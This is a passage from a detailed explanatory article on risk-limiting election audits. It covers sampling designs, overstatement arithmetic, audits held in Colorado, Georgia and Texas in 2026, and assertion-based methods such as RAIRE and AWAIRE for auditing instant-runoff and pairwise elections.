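Officials must commit to the results and the manifest before anyone chooses the sample. They commonly roll ten-sided dice in public and enter the digits as the seed, or starting number, for a published program that picks the ballots. Anyone can then rerun the program and get the same list. Someone who learns the selection early only needs to tamper with the ballots on it. An official who picks the seed in private can keep trying seeds until one gives a convenient sample. If a wrong outcome has a 5% chance of passing with each seed, twenty tries give a 64%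 chance that at least one passes. And if officials could change the reported shares after seeing the sample, the gambler would in effect be betting after seeing the ballots.

### The dispute over machine-printed ballots

The paper ballots must also show what voters chose. A hand-marked ballot does this, apart from the voter's own mistakes, but a ballot-marking device prints whatever its software outputs. Suppose Ash lost to Birch by 48 to 52, but hacked devices switched five of every hundred votes cast from Birch to Ash. The paper ballots would show Ash ahead by 53 to 47, and both an audit and a full hand count would confirm the wrong winner.

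The experiment with altered ballots suggested that few voters are likely to catch the switch. *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) also reports that at a Tennessee polling place in 2018, half the voters didn't look at their printed ballot, and the others spent an average of four seconds on at least eighteen choices. The paper concludes that people who can mark a ballot with a pen should not use these devices.

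In *On the security of ballot marking devices*, Wallach (2019) defends these devices, which help people with low vision or limited motor control to vote and prevent stray marks and votes for too many candidates. In experiments at Rice University, between a third and a half of voters noticed when a machine's summary screen showed choices it had changed. Wallach proposes that officials test randomly chosen devices during voting. If a device alters 1% of ballots, about 300 tests give a 95% chance of catching it, however many people vote. This calculation assumes that the device alters testers' ballots as often as voters' ballots, and Wallach also considers devices that don't.

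Appel and colleagues reply that this would require too many tests to be practical. Even a test that found a fault wouldn't show who had won, so the only remedy would be a new election. They are right about what the audit can guarantee, because the risk limit covers only errors made after the ballot is printed. Auditors read the printed text, so they can catch a barcode that doesn't match it, but they can't catch text that doesn't match the voter's choices. Wallach's argument about accessibility is also sound, but it only supports providing devices for voters who need them, which Appel and colleagues accept, and not requiring everyone to use one.

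### Cost, custody and self-auditing

Critics object that these audits are expensive in close races. Zagórski and colleagues estimated how many ballots each state would have needed to sample for a 90% chance of confirming its 2016 presidential result in one round, with a 10% risk limit. Using the BRAVO method, California would have needed 148 ballots, Wisconsin 229,503 and Michigan about 2.6 million. New Hampshire would have needed more ballots than were cast there.

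Some of this work comes from the method. Real auditors pull ballots in large rounds, and BRAVO is inefficient if they check the score only at the end of each round. The ATHENA rule, designed for rounds, roughly halves the sample sizes, to 110,622 ballots in Wisconsin. Comparing each sampled ballot with its cast vote record can reduce the sample much further, to about 70 ballots for a ten-point margin and 700 for a one-point margin at a 5% risk limit, according to Appel and colleagues. The remaining work is harder to avoid, but a race within a fraction of a point would often go to a recount anyway.

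Another objection is that the audit replaces trust in software with trust in ballot storage. The same is true of any recount, as Georgia's experience in 2020 shows. The state counted about 5 million presidential ballots by hand, but Stark called the exercise useful but not a good audit, according to *Georgia’s Hand Count of 2020 ballots was No Risk-Limiting Audit*. Counting every ballot can't establish that the ballots are the right ones. Appel and colleagues admit that custody rules are uneven and often inadequate, but consider them straightforward to fix. Paper has an advantage here because observers can watch a sealed box without knowing anything about programming.

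The people who run the election also run the audit, whereas in most fields an outside auditor reviews the finished work. Wisconsin Election Integrity's *An Illustrated Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* says that a review after certification can't stop officials from certifying the wrong winner, and suggests that "risk-limiting verification" would be a better name. That explains why the audit happens before certification, but outsiders could still take part in it. They can roll the dice, watch staff pull the ballots, read the votes for themselves and multiply out the score on a calculator. They can't check what happened to the ballot boxes before the audit, so independent observers are most useful during storage and transport.

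## Sampling ballots, batches or ballot records

The audit of Ash's 55–45 win used only the paper ballots and the reported result, a design that auditors call ballot polling. Many voting systems also produce a subtotal for each batch of ballots or a cast vote record for each ballot. Auditors can instead check the paper against the subtotals, in a batch comparison, or against the individual records, in a ballot-level comparison. In a very close race, the choice of design can reduce the sample from millions of ballots to a few thousand.

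### How each design works

In ballot polling, auditors read randomly chosen ballots and update the running score described earlier. They need only organized paper ballots and a reported winner, so the method works with any scanner. It can show that Ash won, but not how accurately the machines counted. If a scanner misread one ballot in a hundred without changing the winner, the auditors probably wouldn't notice, because they never look at what it recorded.

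For a batch comparison, officials first publish the machine subtotals for every batch, such as a precinct or a box of mail ballots. Anyone can check whether these add up to the reported result. Auditors then choose batches at random, and people count every ballot in them by hand. The voting system has to report results by batch, and staff have to keep each batch's paper together. The comparison shows which batches the machines miscounted, but only the net error in each, so a vote wrongly given to Ash and another wrongly given to Birch cancel out.

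A ballot-level comparison starts with the file of cast vote records, from which anyone can rerun the count. Auditors choose records at random, find the matching paper ballots and read them. In Colorado, according to The Colorado Sun, a Democrat and a Republican enter what they see on the paper, and software compares it with the machine's reading. This shows which sampled ballots the scanner misread. But staff must find the right sheet, so the scanner has to keep ballots in order or print an identifier on each one. That is easiest with mail ballots, which are scanned at a central office. Scanners at polling places usually drop ballots into a bin in no reliable order, which helps protect secrecy.

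### Overstatements

An overstatement is the number of votes by which a machine record exaggerates the reported winner's lead over a loser. If the record shows a vote for Ash, the reported winner, and the paper shows a vote for Birch, the record adds one to Ash's lead when it should subtract one, so the overstatement is two. If the record understates the winner's lead, the number is negative and the error is called an understatement.

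| Machine record | Paper shows Ash | Paper shows neither | Paper shows Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Birch | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The overstatements on all the ballots add up to the reported lead minus the true lead. If Ash didn't win, the true lead is zero or less, so the overstatements must total at least the reported lead. Their average must therefore be at least the diluted margin, which is the reported lead divided by the number of ballots the audit samples from.

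The diluted margin can be much smaller than the margin reported in the news. In a Democratic state senate primary in June 2026, Adams County, Colorado (2026) reported 10,550 votes for Adrienne Benavidez and 5,907 for Alex Ryckman. Benavidez led by 28% of their combined votes. But the county sampled from all 95,537 of its ballot cards, or sheets, most of which had no vote in this contest. Dividing her lead of 4,643 votes by the total number of cards gives a diluted margin of 4.86%.

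### Why polling needs so many more ballots

Let *m* be the diluted margin as a fraction, and suppose every ballot has a vote for Ash or Birch. In ballot polling, a vote for Ash multiplies the score by 1 + *m* and a vote for Birch multiplies it by 1 − *m*. Most of these gains and losses cancel out. If the reported shares are right, the natural logarithm of the score rises per ballot by an average of

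½(1 + *m*) ln(1 + *m*) + ½(1 − *m*) ln(1 − *m*) ≈ *m*²/2.

The margin is squared because, with a narrow lead, each vote changes the score less and Ash has fewer surplus votes to push it up. At a 5% risk limit, the score has to reach 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the audit needs about 3 ÷ (*m*²/2), or 6/*m*², ballots.

A ballot-level comparison avoids most of this noise. A vote for Birch that the machine recorded correctly is no evidence against Ash's win. An error on one ballot can overstate the margin by at most two votes, so a wrong outcome requires errors on at least a fraction *m*/2 of the ballots. The chance that *n* random draws miss all of these ballots is at most (1 − *m*/2)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 6/*m*.

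That calculation doesn't tell auditors what to do if they find an error. One common rule multiplies the score after each ballot by

(2.08 − *e*)/(2.08 − *m*),

where *e* is that ballot's overstatement. If the outcome is wrong, *e* averages at least *m*, so the score can't grow on average, and Ville's inequality again limits its chance of reaching 20 to one in twenty. With no discrepancies, the score reaches 20 after about 6.2/*m* ballots. Using 2 instead of 2.08 would reduce this to 6/*m*, but then one two-vote overstatement would multiply the score by zero, and it could never recover.

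| Diluted margin | Ballot polling | Ballot-level comparison, no discrepancies | With one one-vote overstatement | With one two-vote overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 62 | 76 | 130 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 620 | 760 | 1,300 |
| 0.1% | 6,000,000 | 6,200 | 7,600 | 13,000 |

A one-vote overstatement cuts the score roughly in half, and auditors need about 1.4/*m* more clean ballots to make up for it. A two-vote overstatement cuts the score to about 4% of its previous value and more than doubles the sample. Understatements raise the score and so shorten the audit.

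*Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (Brown, 2026) gives a sense of scale for the bottom row. With that many ballots, a diluted margin of 0.1% is a lead of about 2,740 votes. Ballot polling would require more than twice as many draws as there are ballots, so officials would do better to count every ballot by hand. A ballot-level comparison could finish after 6,200 ballots if it found no discrepancies. But even if scanners misread only one ballot in 10,000, a sample that large would have a 46% chance of including at least one error.

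Colorado has usually set a stricter risk limit of 3%, which raises the sample size from 6.2/*m* to about 7.3/*m*. Figures from the Colorado Secretary of State for the 2022 primaries closely match this formula. The Republican primary for governor, with a diluted margin of 3.74%, required 195 records out of about 1.07 million statewide. An audit of only Adams County's Republican votes for US Senate had a slightly narrower margin, 3.47%, so it required 210 records out of 57,962.

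### Batches and summable rules

A batch can contain far more error than a single ballot. If the machine reports 300–200 for Ash in a batch that has 500 votes for Birch, it overstates Ash's margin by 600 votes. Auditors therefore often give batches with more potential error a higher chance of selection.

If every ballot were really for Birch, the overstatements would add up to their maximum, the number of ballots plus Ash's reported lead. The outcome is wrong only if they add up to at least the lead, which is a fraction *m*/(1 + *m*) of that maximum. Under a rule based on this fraction, each batch that matches its subtotal multiplies the score by 1 + *m*, so the score reaches 20 after about 3/*m* matching batches. Auditors therefore need about 30 batches for a margin of 10%, 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

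This is half as many draws as a ballot-level comparison needs, but each draw means counting a whole batch. With 500 ballots per batch, a contest with a one-point margin requires counting about 150,000 ballots, more than polling needs. At that batch size, batch comparison beats polling only when the margin is below about 0.4%. Officials may still prefer batch comparison, because counting a whole box is familiar work and they don't have to search many boxes for single sheets.

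Batch comparison also depends on summability, because the batch subtotals must together determine the winner. Plurality needs one number per candidate from each batch. A pairwise rule needs a matrix from each batch, which takes longer to count by hand, but the matrices can be added in the same way. An instant runoff with ten candidates would need 5,110 numbers from each batch.

A cast vote record holds the voter's whole ranking, so a ballot-level comparison doesn't need summable subtotals. But an overstatement is defined by one candidate's lead over another, and in an instant runoff those leads change from round to round. Auditors therefore first have to break the result into simpler claims about the ballots, called assertions.

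### When only some ballots have records

Many places scan mail ballots centrally, where staff can match each record to its paper ballot, and scan other ballots at polling places, where they can't. Auditors could use ballot polling for all the ballots, but they would then gain nothing from the records they can match.

SUITE, which Kellie Ottoboni, Philip Stark and two colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the two groups separate, using ballot-level comparison for one and ballot polling for the other. Suppose Ash's reported lead is 1,000 votes. If Ash really lost, errors in the two groups must together overstate the lead by at least 1,000. That total could be split between the groups in any way, such as all 1,000 from the mail ballots, or 400 from the mail ballots and 600 from the polling places. The audit can confirm Ash's win only if the two samples together give strong evidence against every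 possible split.

ONEAudit, which Stark proposed in 2023, lets auditors treat all the ballots as one group. It gives every ballot without its own record an artificial one, equal to the average for its batch. In a batch that Ash leads 300–200, each ballot's artificial record is 0.6 of a vote for Ash and 0.4 for Birch, a lead of 0.2. If a sampled ballot turns out to be for Ash, the overstatement is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If it is for Birch, the overstatement is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. When the subtotal is right, these average out to

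0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.

The artificial records are called "overstatement-net-equivalent" (ONE) because they add up to the same totals as the votes the machine counted, which leaves the total overstatement unchanged. The argument about wrong outcomes therefore still holds, but individual ballots now differ from their records even when the machines made no mistakes. Auditors therefore need a rule that is less sensitive to each discrepancy, such as a version of ALPHA, which accepts fractional values.

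The number of extra ballots this requires depends on the batches. If everyone in a batch voted for Ash, the average record matches every ballot and adds no noise. Evenly split batches add the most noise. If a tenth of all ballots came from such batches and the rest had their own records, auditing a one-point margin would require a sample of about 6,000 ballots. That is about ten times the sample for a full ballot-level comparison and a tenth of the sample for ballot polling. If no ballots had records and the whole election were a single batch, ONEAudit would amount to ballot polling.

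An audit can also mix comparisons, using subtotals for polling-place ballots and individual records for mail ballots. Both kinds of comparison measure overstatements in votes, so the audit can account for them together. Every method that relies on subtotals needs a complete set that adds up to the reported result. Otherwise, errors that changed the winner could go undetected in an omitted batch.

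### Colorado in November 2026

Colorado has held risk-limiting audits since 2017. Verified Voting reports that every participating county uses ballot-level comparison and that the one county that hand-counts its ballots is exempt. The state is well suited to this design because nearly 95% of its voters use mail ballots, according to Brown.

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) cap the risk limit for comparison audits at 5% for statewide contests and 10% for countywide ones. The state set the limit at 3% in the Secretary of State's *Risk-limit Set for the 2025 Coordinated Election*, and Adams County used 3% again in the June 2026 primary. The Secretary of State selects the contests to audit, and under state rules the selected contest with the closest diluted margin determines how many cards auditors examine. In June, Adams County examined 191 cards in a single round and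 found no discrepancies.

On November 19, Colorado announced that its audit had confirmed the midterm results. Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026) summarizes the finding as no discrepancies, but also states it more narrowly as no discrepancies caused by voting system errors. The narrower statement allows for discrepancies with other causes, such as auditors misreading a ballot or pulling the wrong sheet.

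Republicans in six counties refused to certify the results anyway, which did not stop the state from certifying the election on November 27. *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the party in Boulder County objected that the audit covered only "races won by wide margins". A wide margin reduces the number of ballots needed and leaves the risk limit unchanged, so it doesn't weaken an audit. But the objection is partly right, since a contest that nobody audits has no risk limit. According to the Colorado Secretary of State, the 2025 audit covered one statewide contest and one target contest in each county that uses voting machines.

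The sample can provide some evidence about other contests too. At a 3% risk limit, 191 clean cards can confirm any contest held entirely within Adams County whose diluted margin is at least 3.8%. They aren't enough for closer races, where errors are most likely to change the outcome. A county sample also can't confirm a statewide winner by itself. The 210 records in Adams County's 2022 Senate audit could show only who led in that county.

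Colorado's audit meets the strict definition of a risk-limiting audit for the contests it targets, as long as officials continue until they either meet the risk limit or count all the ballots by hand. The Colorado Sun reports that the state can hold as many rounds as necessary or order a full recount. FindLaw's *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 1. Elections § 1-7-515. Risk-limiting audits* defines a wrong outcome as one that a full recount would contradict, but it doesn't specify a hand count, and a machine recount would not meet the strict definition.

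### Georgia's twenty contests

Georgia uses batch comparison, and until recently it audited few contests. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that in 2022 Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger chose to audit his own win, which had the widest margin of any statewide race, instead of the much closer US Senate race. In 2024 the state audited the presidential contest. Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024) reports that 381 of 442 batches matched the machine totals exactly.

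The state audited two contests in the May 2026 primary, again with a 5% limit. Twenty people rolled the dice that supplied the seed (Homan, 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month’s election*). The Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) links to the ballot manifests and the machine tallies for every batch in the state, including those outside the sample. On the day the audit began, Raffensperger posted a hash of the tally file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone edited the file. Outsiders could add up the batches and check that officials hadn't altered the tallies after posting the code.

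In November the state audited twenty contests, six of them statewide and the other fourteen for the US House. (WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) calls this a 20-county audit, apparently confusing counties with contests.) Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) gives these figures:

- 600 batches, containing 1,050,204 ballots
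- 1,539,171 checks of one ballot for one contest
- a 99.98% match, which leaves roughly 300 differences
- a risk limit of 5%

Officials said the differences were within the expected error of a hand count. The match rate doesn't measure how often the scanners misread individual ballots, because opposite errors in a batch can cancel out. Canceled errors can't change who won, so they don't weaken the evidence for the outcomes.

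The audit also took a great deal of work. If Georgia could have matched every ballot to a record, and all twenty contests had diluted margins of one percentage point, ballot-level comparisons that found no discrepancies would have needed about 12,400 ballots in total.

Georgia's design meets the strict definition for those twenty contests, provided, as with Colorado's, that officials would have done a full hand count if the sample hadn't confirmed a winner. The twenty contests didn't include the state House race in Seminole County, where the canvass had already revealed the missing votes.

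### Texas's first mandatory audit

Texas passed its audit laws in 2021 and, after several years of pilots, held its first mandatory statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026) reprints the state's announcement, which names the US Senate race as the one to audit. Texas also requires a separate partial hand count of the Senate race, the race for chief justice of the state supreme court, and one race that each county chooses.

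Democrat James Talarico beat Republican Ken Paxton by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. Auditing a margin that wide at a 5% risk limit would take about 420 ballots by polling or 52 by ballot-level comparison. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) quotes the former television correspondent Lara Logan, who called the audit "worse than useless" because it looks at only a fraction of the votes. With a 12-point lead, a small random sample is enough to test the outcome. Logan also demanded a check on voters' eligibility, a separate issue that even the full paper count she wanted would not settle.

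A better reason for caution is that neither the announcement nor Radcliffe's report gives a risk limit or names the design. State officials said counties would compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported results, which could describe either a polling audit or a comparison audit. Radcliffe also writes that auditors "can" examine more ballots if the sample is inconclusive and that a full hand recount "may" follow. Under the strict definition, officials have no such choice, so the Texas audit as described doesn't meet it, even though a 12-point win is among the easiest results to confirm.

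The announcement says that 16 other states conduct similar audits, while the MIT Election Lab counted seven that require risk-limiting audits. Pilots and optional programs may explain part of the difference. A state can also call an audit risk-limiting even if it has no fixed risk limit, so the published rules are a better guide than the name.

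## Auditing an instant-runoff or pairwise result through assertions

To audit an instant runoff, auditors find a few assertions, which are simple claims about the ballots that, if all true, guarantee that the reported winner really won. They test them all on one random sample, and usually don't need to confirm the order in which the other candidates were eliminated.

### Turning a result into averages

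Philip Stark's 2019 framework SHANGRLA ("sets of half-average nulls generate risk-limiting audits") expresses every assertion as a claim that the average of some number over all the ballots is greater than one half. A scoring rule called an assorter gives each ballot its number. In a two-candidate race, a ballot gets 1 if it is for the reported winner, 0 if it is for the loser and ½ otherwise, as in the ALPHA example. The average is above one half exactly when the reported winner has more votes. *RiLACS* (2021) lists plurality, approval and ranked-choice elections among those that reduce to averages of this kind.

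The statistical test no longer depends on the voting rule. Auditors draw a ballot, apply every assorter to it and update a separate running score for each assertion, using a formula such as ALPHA. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) describes the steps. Auditors stop testing an assertion once the sample confirms it, and they certify the winner once every assertion is confirmed.

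Auditors can test every assertion at the full 5% risk limit, as they do for each loser in a plurality race. If the reported winner really lost, at least one assertion is false. The audit could then end early only by confirming that false assertion, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

Auditing through assertions can take extra work even when the reported winner is correct. Auditors can't stop until the score for every assertion reaches 20. An assertion can also be false even though the reported winner won, because the assertions may not cover every way that candidate could win. Either problem can lead to a full hand count that confirms the reported winner.

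### Two kinds of assertion

Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, present an algorithm of that name that chooses assertions for an instant runoff. It uses two kinds:

- Candidate *x* cannot drop out before candidate *y*. This holds if *x* has more first choices than there are ballots ranking *y* above *x*. While *x* is in the race, *x* always has at least those first choices, and *y* can never receive a ballot that ranks *x* higher.
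- Candidate *x* has more votes than candidate *y* when exactly a given set of candidates remains. If so, *x* can't be the next of that set to drop out.

For the first kind, a ballot scores 1 if it ranks *x* first, 0 if it ranks *y* above *x*, and ½ otherwise. For the second kind, it scores 1 if *x* is its highest choice among the remaining candidates, 0 if *y* is, and ½ otherwise.

The 111-ballot election from earlier had 30 a-b-c-d ballots, 30 b-a-c-d, 31 c-a-b-d, 10 d-a-b-c and 10 d-c-b-a. Candidate *d* dropped out first, then *b*, and *a* beat *c* by 70 to 41. Four assertions prove that *a* won. The table lists them with approximate sample sizes at a 5% risk limit for a large election with the same proportions and no errors.

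| Assertion | Votes | Lead | Elimination orders it rules out | Ballot polling | Ballot-level comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* cannot drop out before *d* | 30–20 | 10 | 12 | 340 | 69 |
| *a* has more votes than *b* when *a*, *b* and *c* remain | 40–30 | 10 | 2 | 470 | 69 |
| *a* has more votes than *b* when only they remain | 71–40 | 31 | 2 | 80 | 22 |
| *a* has more votes than *c* when only they remain | 70–41 | 29 | 2 | 90 | 24 |

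Four candidates can be eliminated in 24 orders, and the assertions rule out all 18 in which someone other than *a* wins. For the second assertion, 40 ballots score 1, 30 score 0 and the 41 that count for *c* score ½, so the average is 60.5 ÷ 111, or about 0.545.

The first two assertions both have a margin of 10 votes, but a ballot-polling audit needs a smaller sample to check the first. Only 50 ballots count for one side or the other in the first, compared with 70 in the second, so the sample is less noisy. A comparison audit takes the same effort for both.

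One misread ballot can affect some assertions and not others. If the record shows d-a-b-c and the paper shows d-b-a-c, the record overstates *a*'s lead by two votes in the second and third assertions. The error does not affect the first or fourth.

### Searching the elimination orders

RAIRE searches for assertions by working backward from the end of the count. In all elimination orders where *d* wins, *a* drops out before *d*, so the first assertion rules out all of these orders.

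The orders in which *b* wins are harder because no single assertion covers them. Candidate *a* has 30 first choices, but 40 ballots rank *b* above *a*. The search therefore considers each possible runner-up separately.

- If *a* came second, *b* must have beaten *a* in the final, but *a* wins that contest 71–40.
- If *d* came second, *a* dropped out before *d*, which the first assertion rules out.
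- If *c* came second, the search has to ask who came third. If it was *a*, then *a* had the fewest votes of *a*, *b* and *c*, but *a* had 40 to *b*'s 30. If it was *d*, then *a* dropped out before *d*.

The orders in which *c* wins split up the same way, with the 70–41 final replacing the 71–40 one.

The algorithm estimates the sample size for the easiest assertion against each possible ending. It repeatedly takes the ending with the largest estimate, adds one more candidate to it, and checks whether an assertion that needs a smaller sample is now available. When it reaches a complete order, it has to accept the assertion found along the way that needs the smallest sample. That sets a minimum sample for the whole audit, so the search can then accept any assertion that doesn't need a larger one. If it finds no workable assertion against some complete order, officials have to count every ballot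 by hand.

Anyone can check the four assertions above against the 18 orders by hand, so nobody needs to trust the search itself. For larger elections, Blom and colleagues published a program that draws the tree of orders and marks which assertion cuts off each branch.

### Why the last round misleads

Changing 6 ballots is enough to elect *b*, even though reversing *a*'s 29-vote win in the last round would take 15. If 6 of the 10 d-a-b-c ballots become d-b-a-c, *a* has 34 votes and *b* has 36 after *d* is eliminated. Then *a* is eliminated, and *b* beats *c* by 70 to 41. An audit of the last round alone would take only about 24 comparisons, but it would not test whether *a* belonged in that round.

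The true margin of an instant runoff is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner. To find it, a program has to search the alternative elimination orders for the one that requires the fewest changed ballots. In *Improving the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive Audits of IRV Elections*, Ek, Blom and colleagues (2024) used specialized software on 110 contests, most of them Australian. The software found the margin in 109 of them, but after a week it had no answer for the 2021 Minneapolis mayoral race, which had 19 candidates. In eight of the 109 contests, the last-round margin was larger than the true margin, by 11 to 2,539 ballots.

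In the 2015 election in Lismore, New South Wales, the last-round lead was much larger than the true margin. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Nationals beat the Greens in the last round by 21,660 votes to 19,310, a lead of 2,350. But the Greens had reached that round only 414 votes ahead of Country Labor, which could have received most of the Greens' votes if the Greens had been eliminated instead. The true margin was about 208 votes, or 0.44% of 47,208 ballots.

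RAIRE doesn't require the true margin, but its assertions give a lower bound on it. Changing one ballot can reduce a lead by at most two votes, so an assertion with a 10-vote lead stays true unless at least five ballots change. The winner in the 111-ballot example would therefore still win despite errors on any four ballots.

### Results on real elections

Auditing an instant runoff by confirming every elimination, the most obvious method, can take a great deal of unnecessary work. In an example by Blom and colleagues, the two weakest of five candidates have 500 and 499 votes and can't affect the winner. Confirming which of them was eliminated first would take an estimated 13 million draws from about 22,000 ballots.

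The tests of RAIRE simulated audits of 26 real elections at a 5% risk limit and assumed that every record matched its paper ballot. With ballot-level comparison, 22 of the 26 audits needed less than 1% of the ballots. These are some of the easiest and hardest cases.

| Contest | Candidates | Ballots | True margin, in ballots | Ballot polling | Ballot-level comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor, 2007 | 18 | 149,465 | 50,837 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
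| Minneapolis mayor, 2013 | 36 | 79,415 | 6,949 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 11 | 122,268 | 1,013 | 15.3% | 0.3% |
| San Leandro mayor, 2010 | 7 | 23,494 | 116 | 87.6% | 2.8% |
| Gosford, New South Wales, 2015 | 6 | 48,259 | 102 | Full count | 3.2% |
| Aspen city council, 2009 | 11 | 2,544 | 35 | Full count | 9.4% |

The number of ballots auditors must read depends much more on the margin than on the number of candidates. With 36 candidates, precincts would need to post a table with more than a trillion entries for an instant runoff, but auditors could have confirmed the Minneapolis result by reading about one ballot in 500.

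Ballot polling failed in Gosford and Aspen because changing 102 ballots in Gosford or 35 in Aspen could have reversed the result. Comparison still works for both contests, but only if the records are accurate. When Blom and colleagues put random errors into 1% of Gosford's records, the comparison sample rose from 3.2% of the ballots to 16.3%. With errors in 5% of the records, it rose to 90.1%.

### San Francisco's 2019 pilot

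San Francisco held the first pilot of a risk-limiting audit for an instant runoff after its November 2019 election for district attorney. The voting system could match paper ballots to their electronic records only for votes cast by mail, so the pilot left out ballots cast in person. Chesa Boudin won the election by 86,696 votes to 83,865 in the last round, but Suzy Loftus won among the mail ballots, so the pilot tested whether she had won among those ballots.

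Blom and colleagues, who ran the pilot with the city's elections department, first recounted the records with separate software to check the reported winner. RAIRE then produced eleven assertions, all of the second kind. Three pairs of people entered the votes from 200 randomly chosen ballots in less than an hour, not counting the time to retrieve the paper. The sample confirmed all eleven assertions with a measured risk of 0.3%, under the 5% limit.

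The team concluded that these audits don't inherently take longer than audits of simpler rules. The pilot is good evidence of this for reading and entering ballots, but weaker evidence for a complete audit, because the team skipped the compliance audit, the public dice roll and the public retrieval of ballots. The team also acknowledged that a correct instant-runoff result is more likely to end in a full hand count than a correct plurality result with the same margin, because any one of several tests can hold up the audit.

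### Auditing without cast vote records

RAIRE needs cast vote records to choose its assertions. Most Australian lower-house contests have none, because people sort the ballots into piles by hand. Ek, Stark and colleagues (2023) introduced AWAIRE in *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections*. This method uses the sample to work out which assertions are easiest to test.

For every elimination order that would elect someone other than the reported winner, AWAIRE lists requirements, which are statements that must all be true if that order is correct. In the 111-ballot election, the order *d*, *a*, *c*, *b* requires *b* to have more votes than *a* after *d* is eliminated. Refuting one requirement is enough to reject an order. The audit can stop when it has rejected every order that would elect someone else.

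If auditors rejected an order as soon as any one requirement's score reached 20, each extra requirement would give a true order another chance of being rejected by luck. AWAIRE avoids this by assigning one gambler, as in the earlier example, to each order. Before each draw, the gambler can split the bet among the order's requirements or move it to the one with the strongest evidence against it so far. If the order is true and the gambler uses only past ballots, the bets are never better than fair, so by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20.

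Ek and colleagues simulated ballot-polling audits of the 2015 New South Wales election with a stricter risk limit of 1%. The table compares AWAIRE without records to RAIRE with perfect records.

| Contest | True margin | AWAIRE, no records | RAIRE, perfect records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lismore | 0.44% | 32,534 | 31,034 |
| Monaro | 2.43% | 5,217 | 3,862 |
| Maroubra | 10.1% | 320 | 212 |
| Castle Hill | 27.3% | 65 | 33 |

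Without the records, the audit sample grows by a small percentage when the race is close and by only a few ballots when it isn't. However, these are all polling audits, and ballot-level comparison would need far fewer ballots where it is possible.

AWAIRE also works better than RAIRE when the records are wrong but the reported winner is correct. For the Strathfield contest, Ek and colleagues swapped candidates' names in the records so that the runner-up appeared to drop out early. RAIRE picked assertions that were false on the paper ballots, and its audits nearly always ended in a count of all 46,644 ballots. AWAIRE without records needed 9,821 ballots on average.

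The first version could handle only six candidates, because it tracked every alternative elimination order separately. The 2024 version by Ek and colleagues first tests whether each loser could have won the last round, and considers earlier rounds only for losers the sample can't rule out. It worked on the 36-candidate Minneapolis race, which has about 4 × 10⁴¹ alternative orders, and on artificial contests with 55 candidates. Only 36 of 165,000 simulated audits ran out of time or memory.

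### Colorado's first official steps

Colorado's audit law, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), required the Secretary of State to adopt rules for risk-limiting audits of instant runoffs by January 1, 2026. Before that, counties could use their own procedures if the state had none. A separate state rule requires counties to audit every ranked race before certification, but since 2023 it has let them design the audit, according to Verified Voting's *Colorado Audit Laws*. A county could therefore audit a ranked race without setting a risk limit.

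FairVote's *Election Day 2025* (2025) reports that Fort Collins held its first ranked-choice election in November 2025, with seven candidates for mayor. Larimer County then held two audits: the official one targeted state and county contests, and a separate pilot targeted the mayor's race. The pilot was the first use of Colorado's audit software on a ranked contest. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Larimer County Audit Report* (2025) shows that the official audit examined 208 cards and found no discrepancies. The official audit's 3% risk limit applied to contests such as Proposition MM, a statewide ballot measure, but not to the mayor's race.

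### Pairwise rules

Pairwise results are simple to audit when there is a Condorcet winner. For each loser, auditors test the assertion that more voters rank the winner above that candidate than below. This works for any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. In the 111-ballot election, *a* leads *b* by 31 votes, *c* by 29 and *d* by 71, so three assertions are enough and the smallest margin is 29 votes instead of 10.

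Blom and colleagues compared the two kinds of audit on real ballots from New South Wales and the United States. Every contest had a Condorcet winner, who also won the instant runoff. For ballot-level comparison with a 5% risk limit and errors in 0.2% of the records, the expected sample sizes were usually about the same. Lismore was an exception in both years.

| Contest | Instant runoff | Pairwise |
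|---|---|---|
| East Hills, 2015 | 1,309 | 1,309 |
| Lismore, 2015 | 1,138 | 4,689 |
| Lismore, 2019 | 1,363 | 313 |

Neither instant-runoff nor pairwise results are easier to audit in general. In 2015, the Nationals led Country Labor head to head by only 186 votes, which a pairwise audit has to confirm. The instant-runoff audit could instead confirm the 414-vote gap that had eliminated Country Labor. In 2019, Country Labor won after avoiding elimination by only 360 votes over the Greens. The pairwise audit was easier that year because Country Labor led the Nationals head to head by 1,150 votes.

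Cycles are harder to audit. Ranked Pairs, a rule designed for them, takes the head-to-head results from the largest lead to the smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. In an example by Blom and colleagues, B beats D by 13,000 votes, A beats B by 9,000 and D beats A by 7,000. The rule accepts the first two results, which together place A above D, so it discards the third.

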